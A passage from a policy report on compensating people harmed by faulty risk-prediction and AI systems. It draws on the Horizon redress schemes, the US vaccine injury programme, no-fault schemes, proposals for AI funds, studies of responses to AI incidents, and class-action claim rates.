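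The British rule is fairer to people who are unsure what they have lost, but it gives everyone a reason to ask for an assessment. The government can afford this for a few hundred people, but most seem to have taken the fixed sum. The scheme had paid £319 million by the end of July 2026. This is only slightly more than the roughly £310 million it would have paid if all 505 settled claimants had received £600,000 and 35 others only the first £200,000.

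Most victims of Horizon had no conviction. They had made up false shortfalls from their own pockets or lost their branches, and other schemes cover them. The latest detailed figures are in *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026):

| Scheme | Fixed offer | Claims received | Settled | Unsettled | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall scheme, for people who did not sue | £75,000 | 14,609 | 12,260 | 2,349 | £1,026 million |
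| Scheme for members of the group lawsuit without convictions | £75,000 | 486 | 457 | 29 | £235 million |
| Convictions scheme | £600,000 | 535 | 505 | 30 | £319 million |

An earlier scheme for overturned convictions paid £68 million before it closed, and appeals against shortfall awards had added £17 million. Total compensation was about £1.67 billion. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that it had passed £1.7 billion by October, with 87% of claims settled. Wrongly prosecuted subpostmasters have until summer 2027 to apply.

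About three-quarters of the settled claims in the shortfall scheme ended with the fixed sum. In the group lawsuit scheme, only 158 of 457 people took the £75,000. The others preferred an assessment and received around £700,000 on average. People who join a lawsuit have usually lost more than those who don't, which helps explain this preference. A low flat-rate award suited most people in the shortfall scheme but would have badly undercompensated those in the lawsuit scheme.

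The shortfall scheme also shows how many people an early deadline can exclude. It had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and has accepted another 12,192 since then. If the Post Office had turned away the later claimants, it would have excluded 83% of the total. The first people to settle received less than later claimants could get, so the scheme has paid about £120 million in top-ups. Some late claimants may not have had a real shortfall, and the Post Office is still checking the evidence for some of them.

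Claimants also had reason to distrust the people running the schemes. The Post Office, which had prosecuted subpostmasters, at first handled compensation for overturned convictions. The National Audit Office records that the government took over the unfinished claims in June 2025. The Post Office still runs the shortfall scheme. In its *Government responds to Horizon Inquiry report recommendations* (2025), the government said it would consider creating an independent body for future scandals.

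Who should pay is also unresolved. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee urged Fujitsu, the company behind Horizon, to make an interim payment immediately, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

### What carries over to risk tools

Convictions are rare compared with flags. The US registry recorded 147 exonerations in 2024, while Michigan's unemployment agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud in about two years. Courts may be able to hear 147 claims individually, but not 40,000. The sums paid for wrongful convictions would also be too large for wrongful flags. Paying £75,000 to each of the 49,500 honest people flagged by the imaginary benefits agency would cost £3.7 billion.

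Payment by the day would be easier to adapt. HMRC knows when it stopped and restarted each family's child benefit. At an illustrative rate of £2 a day, a family that went 60 days without the benefit would receive £120 on top of the backdated money, without filling in a form. Paying £120 to each of the 14,400 claimants HMRC has confirmed as eligible would cost about £1.7 million, compared with the £3,200 HMRC had paid in compensation by April 2026. A daily rate suits stopped payments and frozen accounts, where the harm grows with time, but not a refused loan or a lost job offer.

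The German law also depends on a clear event, either the acquittal or the end of the case. A reversed benefits decision could trigger payment in the same way. But an insurer that turns down a customer because of a fraud score may never review the case, so no event would trigger payment.

The mass quashing of Horizon convictions could be a model for reversing decisions based on a faulty tool. Parliament defined which convictions to quash by facts that were mostly in existing records, such as the offence, the date and the prosecutor. An agency could define the affected decisions by the version of the tool, the date of the flag and the type of decision, provided it had logged them. But officials could not trace 40 of the 944 Horizon records, even though criminal courts have long had reason to keep careful files. Agencies have had much less reason to record every flag, particularly those that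 staff checked and dismissed.

The English test, which requires proof of innocence beyond reasonable doubt, would be the worst part of wrongful conviction compensation to copy for people harmed by risk scores. Courts test the evidence for a conviction before they punish anyone, whereas an agency can stop a benefit because of a score. Under the English test, a student who could not document where she had slept ten years earlier would get no compensation, even if the agency had never had good evidence against her.

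## No-fault compensation schemes and proposals to extend them to AI

Germany compensates people who are detained and later acquitted, regardless of whether anyone was at fault. Larger no-fault schemes cover injuries from vaccines, accidents and medical treatment, and several legal scholars have proposed similar funds for harm caused by AI. Such a fund could help wrongly flagged people, who often can't sue because a false positive can occur without anyone breaking a rule. However, the proportion of people harmed could be much higher than with vaccines, which injure very few recipients, because a fraud tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

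### The US vaccine scheme

In the 1970s and 1980s, families sued American vaccine makers so often that some companies left the market and others raised their prices. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, as KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) recounts. Manufacturers fund it through a tax of US$0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, according to Rizek's *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (2025). A combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is therefore taxed at US$2.25.

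An official table lists 14 injuries, the vaccines associated with each, and how soon the symptoms must begin. Suppose a man gets a flu vaccine, and within two days his shoulder becomes painful and stiff. The table includes shoulder injuries, so if his is severe enough, the scheme presumes that the vaccination caused it. The government must then pay unless it proves that something else probably did. If the pain had begun two weeks later, he would have to prove the cause himself, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), requires a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. He does not have to show in either case that the manufacturer or the nurse made a mistake.

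Awards cover medical expenses and lost income, plus up to US$250,000 for pain and suffering. The scheme also pays the claimant's lawyer, usually even if the claim fails, and the lawyer may not take a share of the award. In return, an injured person can't sue the manufacturer for more than US$1,000 without first going through the scheme. She may withdraw and sue if she has no decision after 240 days, but the law restricts what she can sue for.

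Claimants have done much better in recent years, according to figures in *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that helps run the scheme.

| Period | Claims decided | Compensated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 to August 2026 | 26,670 | 13,310 | 50% |
| Financial years 2011 and 2012 | 4,870 | 528 | 11% |
| Financial year 2025 | 1,307 | 1,049 | 80% |

The share was low in 2011 and 2012 because the scheme dismissed a large backlog of claims that vaccines had caused autism, for which it found no credible evidence. The share has since risen, partly because the government added shoulder injuries to the table in 2017.

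Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but they take two to three years on average because the scheme has too few people to decide claims. The law allows only eight special masters, the officials who act as judges. The scheme has enough money. Its trust fund held US$4.66 billion in September 2025 and had earned US$169 million in interest over the year, more than the US$143 million that claimants received. A fund for wrong flags could also have too few people to decide claims, however high its levy was.

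### Who controls the table

A scheme's table is a legal document as well as a summary of the evidence. The law professor Dorit Reiss says in a KFF Health News article that the table can include injuries for policy reasons even if the evidence is weak, because the scheme is meant to be generous in cases of doubt. Whoever controls the table therefore has a great deal of power.

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, called the scheme corrupt in 2025 without offering evidence. In December its advisory commission met for the first time in over a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Childhood Vaccine Injuries Group to Meet Under Kennedy Pressure* (2025). The following month, the government stopped recommending several vaccines for all children. Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program* (2026) reported that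 this could lead to changes in the scheme, which covers vaccines recommended for routine use. A federal court suspended the new recommendations on 16 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. In October Kennedy began a new effort to document health problems reported after vaccination, but the table still listed 14 injuries (The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*).

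Adding a poorly supported injury to the table could empty the fund. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *VICP works. That’s why trial lawyers want to destroy it* cites an estimate that autism claims would cost nearly US$100 billion at first and about US$30 billion a year after that. The estimate comes from an opponent of the change, but even a twentieth of the initial sum would empty the fund. The law, as reproduced by the legislation-tracking website PolicyRisk, allows payment only from the fund. If money runs short, the scheme pays claims in the order in which they were decided, so people with well-supported injuries could wait behind people with poorly supported ones. The secretary can't change the table quickly, because the law requires a review by the commission and 180 days of public comment.

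Congress has also left the US$250,000 limit on compensation for pain and suffering unchanged since 1986, although consumer prices have roughly tripled. A bill introduced in July 2026 would raise the limit and give people five years to claim instead of three, according to the office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett. It would also raise the tax to US$2.20 per dose, PolicyRisk reports. A fund for people wrongly flagged by risk predictions could keep inflation from eroding its payments by linking them to prices from the start.

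### New Zealand and the Nordic countries

New Zealand's accident scheme has covered all personal injury since 1974, including injuries from falls, car crashes and medical treatment. People it covers can't sue for damages. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes how the scheme handles medical cases. Staff of the Accident Compensation Corporation, the public body in charge, gather the evidence and send the patient a written decision, which the patient can appeal. A levy on workers pays for injuries to people with jobs, and general taxation pays for everyone else's.

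A patient qualifies if her injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given her health at the time. Between 1992 and 2005, patients also had to show that a medical error had occurred. Dropping that requirement made more people eligible for compensation and the scheme more expensive.

The New Zealand scheme would not help most wrongly flagged people, because it focuses on physical injury. It covers psychological harm without a physical injury only in special cases, such as after sexual abuse, and does not cover purely financial loss. Someone wrongly accused of benefit fraud could still sue, but would face the usual difficulties. The scheme's approach to evidence is more useful for risk tools. The corporation that runs the scheme collects the evidence, and an agency that flags people already holds most of the records.

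Sweden and Denmark have patient insurance schemes that base compensation mainly on whether the harm was avoidable. Roughly speaking, a patient is compensated if an experienced specialist would have prevented the injury, even if her own doctor acted reasonably for someone with less experience. Some of the rules also allow avoidability to be judged in hindsight.

An assessor could judge whether a wrong flag was avoidable by asking whether an experienced official with the available records would have cleared the person. Many of the British families whose child benefit HMRC stopped would qualify, because a check of payroll records later cleared them. This would cost less than compensating every false positive, since people whom no reasonable check could have cleared would get nothing. But if an assessor had to examine each case, administrative costs could use up the savings. It would be simpler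 to decide once that everyone whom the payroll check later cleared had suffered avoidable harm.

### Proposals for AI

Most of the proposals concern AI other than risk tools. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed no-fault fund, modelled on the vaccine scheme, for people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, where firms test new products under official supervision and with temporary exemptions from some rules. Tran proposes this because the exemptions can make it harder for an injured person to sue, and the complexity of AI can make it hard to prove who was at fault. Tran also argues that a state that designs and supervises a test helps create the risk. That argument applies even more strongly to a benefits agency, which chooses the tool, sets the threshold and acts on the flags.

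Tran also expects a fund to relieve small firms and increase public trust. But the paper is only a three-page outline, and it leaves open whether the fund would replace lawsuits or supplement them, and how governments and firms would share the cost. Tran calls for public funding, although manufacturers fund the vaccine scheme.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three policies for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as shopping with little supervision. The first lets victims sue, the second gives developers immunity from lawsuits if they accept audits or publish information about their systems, and the third creates a no-fault fund with set payments for different types of harm. Haykel suggests starting with small trials, possibly in automated administrative systems, which makes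 this the proposal closest to the case of people wrongly flagged by risk predictions.

Immunity would serve a flagged person poorly, because she would lose her claim and gain only a tool that might be somewhat better. Haykel raises the possibility of limiting immunity to claims by a developer's customers, so that outsiders could still sue. A person flagged by a lender's software did not choose that software, so she should count as an outsider.

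In *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, Soyer and Tettenborn (2023) propose new liability rules for England and Wales instead of a fund. If defective AI injures or kills someone, the firm that used or supplied it would have to pay without proof of fault, subject to some defences. For harm to dignity or reputation, a court would ask whether the AI's decision would have been negligent if a human had made it. They would leave the law on property damage and purely financial loss as it is, because they don't think AI adds enough risk to justify a change.

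Under these rules, a woman whom a lender falsely recorded as a fraudster might get damages for harm to her reputation, but would have no new claim for the €600 she paid in extra borrowing costs. Treating financial loss as less serious than physical injury makes sense when comparing one refused loan with one broken leg, but is less convincing when the same faulty tool costs 10,000 people €600 each, because they lose €6 million in total and hardly any of them can afford to sue.

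Two earlier papers explain why fault can be a poor basis for compensation. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose AI system is 76% confident in a diagnosis. She follows its advice, but the diagnosis is wrong and the patient receives a dangerous treatment. It is hard to blame her, because the hospital told her to use the system and it usually performs better than a specialist. An official who has a long queue of cases and acts on a fraud flag is in much the same position. *In support of “no-fault” civil liability rules for artificial intelligence* (Marchisio, 2021) proposes a no-fault scheme that would compensate people only if the system's makers were not negligent and had followed scientifically validated standards. Someone would still have to investigate the makers before the fund could pay, which would bring back much of the delay that a no-fault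 scheme is supposed to avoid.

### What a fund would pay for

The vaccine table links each vaccine to injuries and time periods. A similar table for wrong flags could link each action an organisation takes to the harm that usually follows. The entries below are only illustrative.

| What happened after the flag | Presumed harm | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Agency stopped a benefit and later restored it | Late fees, borrowing costs, distress | Until one month after the back payment |
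| Agency took money from wages or a bank account | Late fees, borrowing costs, distress | Until one month after the refund |
| Lender refused a loan, and the person borrowed elsewhere | Extra interest | Loans agreed within 60 days |
| Investigator visited or interviewed the person | Distress and lost time | The visit or interview |

In a vaccine case, it is usually clear that the claimant had the vaccine and became ill, and the dispute is about whether the vaccine caused the illness. When an automated system flags someone and their payment is stopped, the organisation's records should show that the flag was the reason. But the two sides may disagree about whether the suspicion was true, and a table of presumed harms can't settle that.

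A no-fault fund would need to specify which events count as proof that a flag was wrong. A successful appeal is the obvious one, but few people appeal. The fund could also pay when the agency confirms that someone was eligible, or when it closes an investigation without finding wrongdoing. Paying after closed investigations would compensate some guilty people whom investigators failed to catch. None of these events would help someone denied a loan because a tool predicted that she would default, since nobody can check the prediction if the loan is never made. The fund could pay her if the prediction relied on false data, but not simply because she believes she would have repaid.

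A no-fault fund would also have to decide whether to pay for distress. After an agency returns the money, the remaining harm is often worry, lost time and small costs for which few people keep receipts. Requiring proof of financial loss would save the fund money, but it might then reach as few people as HMRC did when it compensated 51 families. Assessing distress individually would mean examining medical and personal histories to award small sums. Paying everyone the same amount would avoid both problems. The Dutch student finance agency intends to do this by paying €500 to each student it visited but did not penalise. People with serious losses would still need an individual assessment or a court claim.

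### The levy per flag

The imaginary benefits agency from the first section flags 58,500 people a year, of whom 49,500 are honest. Paying each honest person €300 would cost €14.85 million, which a levy of about €254 per flag would cover. In general, the levy per flag is (1 − *p*)(*c* + *a*), where *p* is the precision, *c* the payment and *a* the administrative cost per payment. If each payment cost €50 to administer, the levy would rise to €296.

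Vaccines need a much smaller levy because compensated injuries are rare. HRSA reports 11,050 compensated claims for about 5.65 billion doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, or roughly two per million. At the average award of about US$138,000 in the 2025 financial year, compensation comes to around 27 cents a dose. The payment for a wrong flag is hundreds of times smaller than the average vaccine award, but 85% of this agency's flags would lead to a payment.

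The agency could reduce the number of payments by checking flags before acting on them. If staff cleared 80% of the honest people before anyone lost money or had to answer questions, the fund would pay only 9,900 people. The levy would fall to €51 per flag before administrative costs, though the agency would also have to pay for the checks.

A levy can also be unfair to careful agencies, such as a second agency that has a similar population but uses the stricter threshold from the first section.

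| | Flags | Wrong flags | Payments at €300 | Levy per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agency | 58,500 | 49,500 | €14.85 million | €254 |
| Second agency | 15,900 | 9,900 | €2.97 million | €187 |
| Both in one fund | 74,400 | 59,400 | €17.82 million | €240 |

If both pay €240 per flag, the second agency contributes about €840,000 more than its own errors cost, and the first contributes that much less. Haykel warns that developers with the safest systems may leave a voluntary fund for this reason. The fund would then be left with the worst systems and have to raise its levy. To prevent this, membership would have to be compulsory, or each system would need its own rate.

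Setting a separate rate for each tool requires a reliable estimate of how often that tool is wrong. If the agency decides who was innocent and pays for each of them, it saves money by clearing fewer people. Outside auditors could instead examine a random sample of flags and use the results to set the levy for all flags. For the first agency, a sample of 400 would usually put the levy within about €11 of the right amount, provided the auditors could find out whether each flag in the sample was wrong.

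When the user is a private lender, the levy works much like the vaccine tax, and customers will probably pay part of it through higher prices. When the user is a government agency, taxpayers fund both the agency and the levy. The levy can still influence the agency if it comes out of the agency's own budget, because the people who decide whether to use the tool then see the cost. In this example, the levy adds €1,650 to the cost of each correct flag, which might make the tool uneconomical if the typical fraud is small. If the finance ministry reimburses the agency, the levy loses this influence. If the ministry refuses and the agency saves money by answering fewer calls, the levy leaves benefit recipients with worse service. A government could also make the tool's supplier pay part of the levy, but the supplier would probably include this in its price.

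### Would a fund weaken deterrence?

Critics often object that organisations will be less careful if a shared fund pays for their mistakes. The vaccine levy does little to discourage this, because manufacturers pay the same rate whatever their safety record. The scheme's payment statistics can't show whether the flat rate made vaccines less safe. A flat levy would be riskier for risk prediction tools, because many go into use without any outside approval, whereas regulators test vaccines before approving them and monitor them afterwards.

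Marchisio argues that liability can't deter harm when an autonomous system causes it without any fault in its design or use. This may be right for a freak accident involving a self-driving car. But an agency that sets a risk threshold can estimate beforehand how many honest people it will flag, so charging it for false positives could lead it to choose a different threshold even if it hasn't been negligent.

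One remedy is to let the fund recover its costs. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the responsible company can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the company. A fund for people wrongly flagged by risk prediction tools could likewise pay them before fault is settled, and later charge an agency the full cost if it had ignored warnings about its tool.

The existing system of appeals and lawsuits doesn't deter much either. The Australian government lost hundreds of Robodebt appeals without changing how it calculated debts, and most wrongly flagged people never sue. Supporters of no-fault schemes also expect staff to report mistakes more readily when nobody is trying to assign blame. Holm and colleagues mention this argument but don't measure the effect.

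### Costs and disputes over causation

The vaccine scheme's costs support some of the critics' concerns. Claims averaged 466 a year in the financial years 2005 to 2014 and 1,238 a year from 2015 to 2025. KFF attributes the increase partly to the addition of shoulder injuries. The average award fell because these injuries are usually less serious, but legal costs did not fall.

| Financial year | Average award | Claimants' lawyers' fees and costs per US$1 awarded |
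|---|---|---|
| 2015 | US$402,000 | 10 cents |
| 2025 | US$138,000 | 45 cents |

The yearly comparison is rough because the scheme sometimes pays the lawyer and the claimant in different years. Still, it suggests that a process involving lawyers, medical records and a judge becomes inefficient for smaller sums, and it would be absurd for €300. A fund for people wrongly flagged would have to pay most of them automatically, using the agency's records, and keep legal procedures for large claims.

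Disputes over causation also persist. According to Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025), the vaccine scheme compensated 1,452 people between June 2024 and November 2025. The health department conceded 592 of these claims. It did not accept that the other 860 people were entitled to compensation, but it settled 691 of their claims, about half of all those compensated. These negotiated settlements spare both sides a hearing, but they still take time and leave open whether the vaccine caused the injury.

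Another American scheme shows how hard it can be to win compensation without a presumption of causation. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program covers vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies, including covid vaccines. It doesn't require proof of fault either, but it has no table of presumed injuries for covid vaccines, requires stronger evidence and doesn't pay for lawyers. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, or 1.9%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Only 90 people had received money. Many of the other claims may have been weak or lacked medical records, so the strict test may not be the only reason for the low approval rate. But a no-fault fund for AI could still reject almost every claim if it required people to prove exactly how a flag had harmed them.

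A presumption of causation would be easier to justify for wrong flags than for many vaccine injuries, because an agency can log the flag, the decision and the date it stopped a payment, whereas a doctor often has to infer what caused an illness. Disputes would remain over larger losses. If a man loses his business a year after an agency froze his account, nobody can tell from a table whether the business would have failed anyway.

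### Giving up the right to sue

Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers because it feared that they would stop making vaccines. That reason hardly applies to an agency that uses a fraud-detection tool. Some claimants have also got around the limit by filing a claim with the compensation scheme and then withdrawing it so that they can sue, in which case the scheme only delays the lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service describes a lawyer who did this with about 320 claims, many of them over Gardasil, a vaccine against HPV.

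No-fault payments can also keep evidence hidden, since nobody has to find out why the tool was wrong. Robodebt victims could seek more money only because an inquiry uncovered what officials had known. If each of them had accepted €300 in return for giving up all claims, the second settlement might never have happened. A fund for wrong flags could let people keep the right to sue, with the €300 deducted from any damages they win. Few would go to court over a short interruption in their benefits, but those who had lost a home or a job still could.

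## Incident collections, surveys and experiments on what harmed people get and want

Funds for people harmed by AI are still mostly proposals. When the press reports that an AI system has harmed somebody, the usual response is a public statement, and compensation follows in about one case in sixteen. In an experiment, job seekers valued a right to appeal almost as much when a system rarely made mistakes as when it often did. Class action records suggest that most people don't get money if they have to apply for it.

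### What followed 1,060 incidents

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of controversies over AI and automation that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. They identified ten kinds of response in a sample of 200 incidents, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for these responses in the rest.

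| Type of response | Share of incidents | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 54% | Statement by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigation (34%), legal action (17%) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fine or other punishment (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 28% | Content removal or product recall (11%), redesign (11%), new law or policy (7%), discontinuation (4%) |

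The categories are broad. Acknowledgement includes companies that deny everything, and remedies include fines, although that money normally goes to the state. The most relevant figure for a wrongly flagged person is the 65 incidents that led to compensation. In one of them, a background-check company and its subsidiary provided US$10.5 million to people affected by inaccurate reports.

Harmed people brought much of the legal action themselves. Affected users took legal action in 84 incidents and other affected people in 27, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. These counts conflict with the paper's discussion, which attributes more lawsuits to regulators and advocacy groups than to those directly affected.

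The language model agreed with human coders on 87% of actions in a test sample, which leaves a lot of room for error in counting a response as rare as compensation. If the model wrongly recorded compensation in just 2% of the incidents without any, up to 20 of the 65 recorded cases would be mistakes. It may also have missed some real payments.

Relying on press reports biases the 6% figure in both directions. Journalists prefer dramatic cases, in which a company has the most reason to pay, but they miss confidential settlements and quiet refunds. Many of the lawsuits were also still open when the study ended. The collection includes offensive chatbots and copyright disputes as well. It counts each incident once, whether it harmed one man or 400,000 people, so the 6% is not an individual's chance of being paid.

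### Six ways of resisting

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* follows 43 disputes from the first complaint to the outcome. In each, somebody made a specific demand of the organisation that built, used or governed an AI system. The organisations resisted in six ways:

| Form of resistance | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that only its customers made hiring decisions |
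| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that an algorithm had given some disabled people more home care, although nearly half had lost a substantial amount |
| Restricting who can complain, and where | Clearview AI, a face recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
| Defending the system | Detroit's police chief blamed Porcha Woodruff's false arrest on poor investigative work, not on face recognition |
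| Keeping information secret | Teachers in Houston at first could not examine the formula that rated their work, because it was proprietary |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted an audit of the whole system |

Some of these arguments may be right. A detective who treats a weak match as proof has investigated poorly, whatever the software did. Courts rejected Workday's and Clearview's arguments, but the people suing still had to spend time and money answering them.

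The researchers recorded compensation in six of the 43 disputes. Individuals tended to get compensation when they could document the harm and trace it to one organisation's decision. For instance, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and he overpaid for his ticket. The airline had to compensate him, although it argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the Workday case, by contrast, the alleged discrimination was spread over thousands of applicants and many employers, and the dispute was still unresolved.

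These conditions are plausible, but they don't guarantee payment. Woodruff's arrest was well documented and clearly the work of one police department, yet the researchers recorded a change in the department's practice and no compensation. They derived the conditions from 43 well-publicised disputes, so the conditions need testing on other cases.

Organisations may also change a system without paying anyone. Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the lawsuits over harm to teenagers had ended.

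### Idaho's home-care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. More than a dozen of them sued in 2012 after a new budgeting tool reduced their support, in some cases by more than 50%, according to Courthouse News. The tool estimated how much care people needed, not their risk, but people whose needs it underestimated had to challenge a number they could not check, as people wrongly flagged by a risk tool do.

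In March 2016 a federal court ruled that the tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated their constitutional right to due process. The state then agreed to replace it under a settlement that the court approved in January 2017. The settlement affected about 4,000 people, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the parties then hoped to have a new tool within two years. When they did not, the court set a deadline of June 2022, which the state also missed. The publisher of the replacement refused to let the people being assessed see the user's manual. The court ruled that those people must be able to see it in some circumstances, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho. In March 2025 the judge held the state's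 health department in contempt and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. By January 2026 the department was back at "square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The civil liberties group that represents the plaintiffs lists the case as "Won" on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* presents Idaho as an example of strategic delay. The judge viewed the department more favorably, finding that it had made serious efforts to comply. The plaintiffs' lawyers had belonged to the working group that compared the candidate tools, and apparently nobody asked whether the manual would be public. The department's main failing was to postpone the launch in 2022 without asking the court, to avoid running the old and new assessments side by side.

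The most useful part of the settlement may be its temporary protection. Until a new tool is ready, each person's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The delay has therefore cost existing recipients much less than the original cuts would have. People who joined later have no older budget to return to, but Medicaid will pay a trained representative to help them appeal.

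The protection covers budgets but not the supply of care. News From The States describes a bill that would cut payments to care providers by US$21.8 million, partly because lawmakers had approved an earlier increase expecting the new tool to come into use. If providers leave, people with protected budgets may be able to buy less help.

### Do people value a right to appeal?

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems. Each person made eight such choices. The researchers varied six features at random to measure each one's effect separately.

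| Change to the system | Increase in the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 percentage points |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI suggesting or screening | 27.2 points |
| A human reviews a rejection on appeal | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
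| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

Respondents therefore chose a system with an appeal about 58% of the time and one without an appeal about 42% of the time.

An appeal process could reverse three times as many wrongful rejections when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejects 10%. But respondents valued appeals about equally in both cases, and the difference was probably less than three points. They may want to be heard whether or not it changes the result. They may also have doubted that an employer with such a bad system would run a good appeal process, or not have thought through how the two numbers interact. Whatever the reason, an organisation could probably win approval by offering appeals that rarely correct anything, so approval of an appeal process is a poor measure of redress.

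In this experiment a human reviewed every appeal, so the results can't show how people would feel about review by a machine. Older studies cited by Wang and colleagues suggest that the reviewer's identity may matter less than one would expect. Lyons and colleagues found in 2022 that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it. In a 2023 study by Yurrita and colleagues, people valued being able to contest a loan decision, but adding a human supervisor did not make the decision seem fairer. Both studies predate today's AI systems, and people who now use such systems every day might answer differently.

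What people say they value also differs from what they do. The imaginary appeals involved no forms, delay or risk of losing, whereas patients and doctors contest only about one in nine refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers. People can sincerely value a right that they are too ill or too busy to use. Respondents rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 out of 5, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at only 2.85. An employer therefore can't assume that applicants accept its system just because many people apply. A benefits agency has even less reason to assume this, because its claimants can't go elsewhere.

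### Money, an apology or a changed system

There is much less evidence about what people want once a system has harmed them. The hiring experiment did not offer money or an apology, and its respondents only imagined being rejected.

Real cases give some clues about what harmed people want. Robert Williams sought an apology and a change in police practice before he sued Detroit. Most Dutch parents claiming additional damage chose the slower route, which let them talk to a person, while most people who settled in the Post Office's shortfall scheme took the fixed sum. In Idaho, the court appointed an outsider, called a special master, to help find a new assessment tool. People who use the disability services wanted the special master to provide clear information, make quick progress and "speak directly with members and treat us like human beings", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds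 online update on assessment tool* (2025).

These examples suggest that many people want contact with a person and an end to the dispute as well as money. But their choices also depended on what was available. A subpostmaster may take a fixed sum because she is exhausted, and the group in Idaho was describing a court official rather than a compensation scheme. A better test would ask people who had been wrongfully investigated to choose between, for example, €500 alone and €300 with a written explanation and evidence that the agency had fixed its tool.

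An agency doesn't have to wait for the answer. Once it knows what went wrong, an apology and an explanation cost little, and it can send them with the payment.

### Claim forms and automatic payment

*Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study, reports how many people claim compensation from class action settlements. It covers 149 consumer settlements, mostly large ones from 2013 to 2015, using records that the commission ordered seven settlement administrators to provide. Where people had to file a claim, the median settlement received claims from 9% of those notified. The average was 4% when larger settlements were given more weight.

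| How administrators notified people | Average share who claimed, weighted by size |
|---|---|
| Posted packet, usually with a claim form | 10% |
| Postcard with a detachable claim form | About 10% |
| Postcards overall | 6% |
| Email | 3% |

Posting people a claim form may raise take-up, but companies that do so may also have better customer records. Notices that announced the payment prominently in plain English had higher claim rates too. The researchers found no significant relationship between take-up and the length of the form, the documents required or the typical payment. Bloomberg Law adds that requiring people to declare "under penalty of perjury" that their claim was true made no significant difference either.

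So a shorter form may not be enough, perhaps because many people never get as far as filling it in. The FTC also ran an online experiment with emailed notices, in which only 49% of respondents recognised that the email was about a settlement or refund, and 41% understood what they had to do to get the money. A condensed version made the next step clearer, but respondents found it more suspicious. They were also less likely to say they would open the email when the subject line gave the refund amount. The emails were imitations, so real behaviour could differ. But people whom an agency has already falsely accused of fraud have even more reason to distrust an unexpected message from it.

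Automatic payment removes the need for a claim form. When the FTC posts refund cheques to known customers, 67% of recipients cash them. When people have to apply, 5% to 20% do so, and about 95% of those cash their cheques. The share of eligible people who end up with the money is therefore 3.5 to 14 times as large when cheques are posted automatically. Public Citizen (2019) concluded from the study's low claim rates and high cashing rates that settlements should avoid claim forms wherever possible.

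The FTC's comparison probably exaggerates the effect of requiring people to apply, because the agency does so when it lacks a good list of customers, and some of those customers may never hear about the refund. Australia's Robodebt settlements are a better comparison in this respect, because they involved much the same people and the same government records. Payment was automatic in 2021, but when people had to register for the second settlement, only about a third or fewer registered.

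Take-up may also be higher when people have lost more. In Michigan's unemployment case, 39% of eligible people claimed, a rate that would rank in the top tenth of the FTC's settlements. Payments for economic losses in Michigan averaged thousands of dollars, while the typical payment was US$69 or less in half of the FTC's settlements. The FTC's data show no relationship between payment and take-up, but there may be one for much larger sums.

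Of the 49,500 honest people the imaginary benefits agency flagged, a claims process would reach about 4,500 at the FTC's median rate and 19,300 at Michigan's. Posted cheques would reach 33,200 at the FTC's cashing rate. An agency that still pays these people a benefit could reach nearly all of them by adding the compensation to their next payment.

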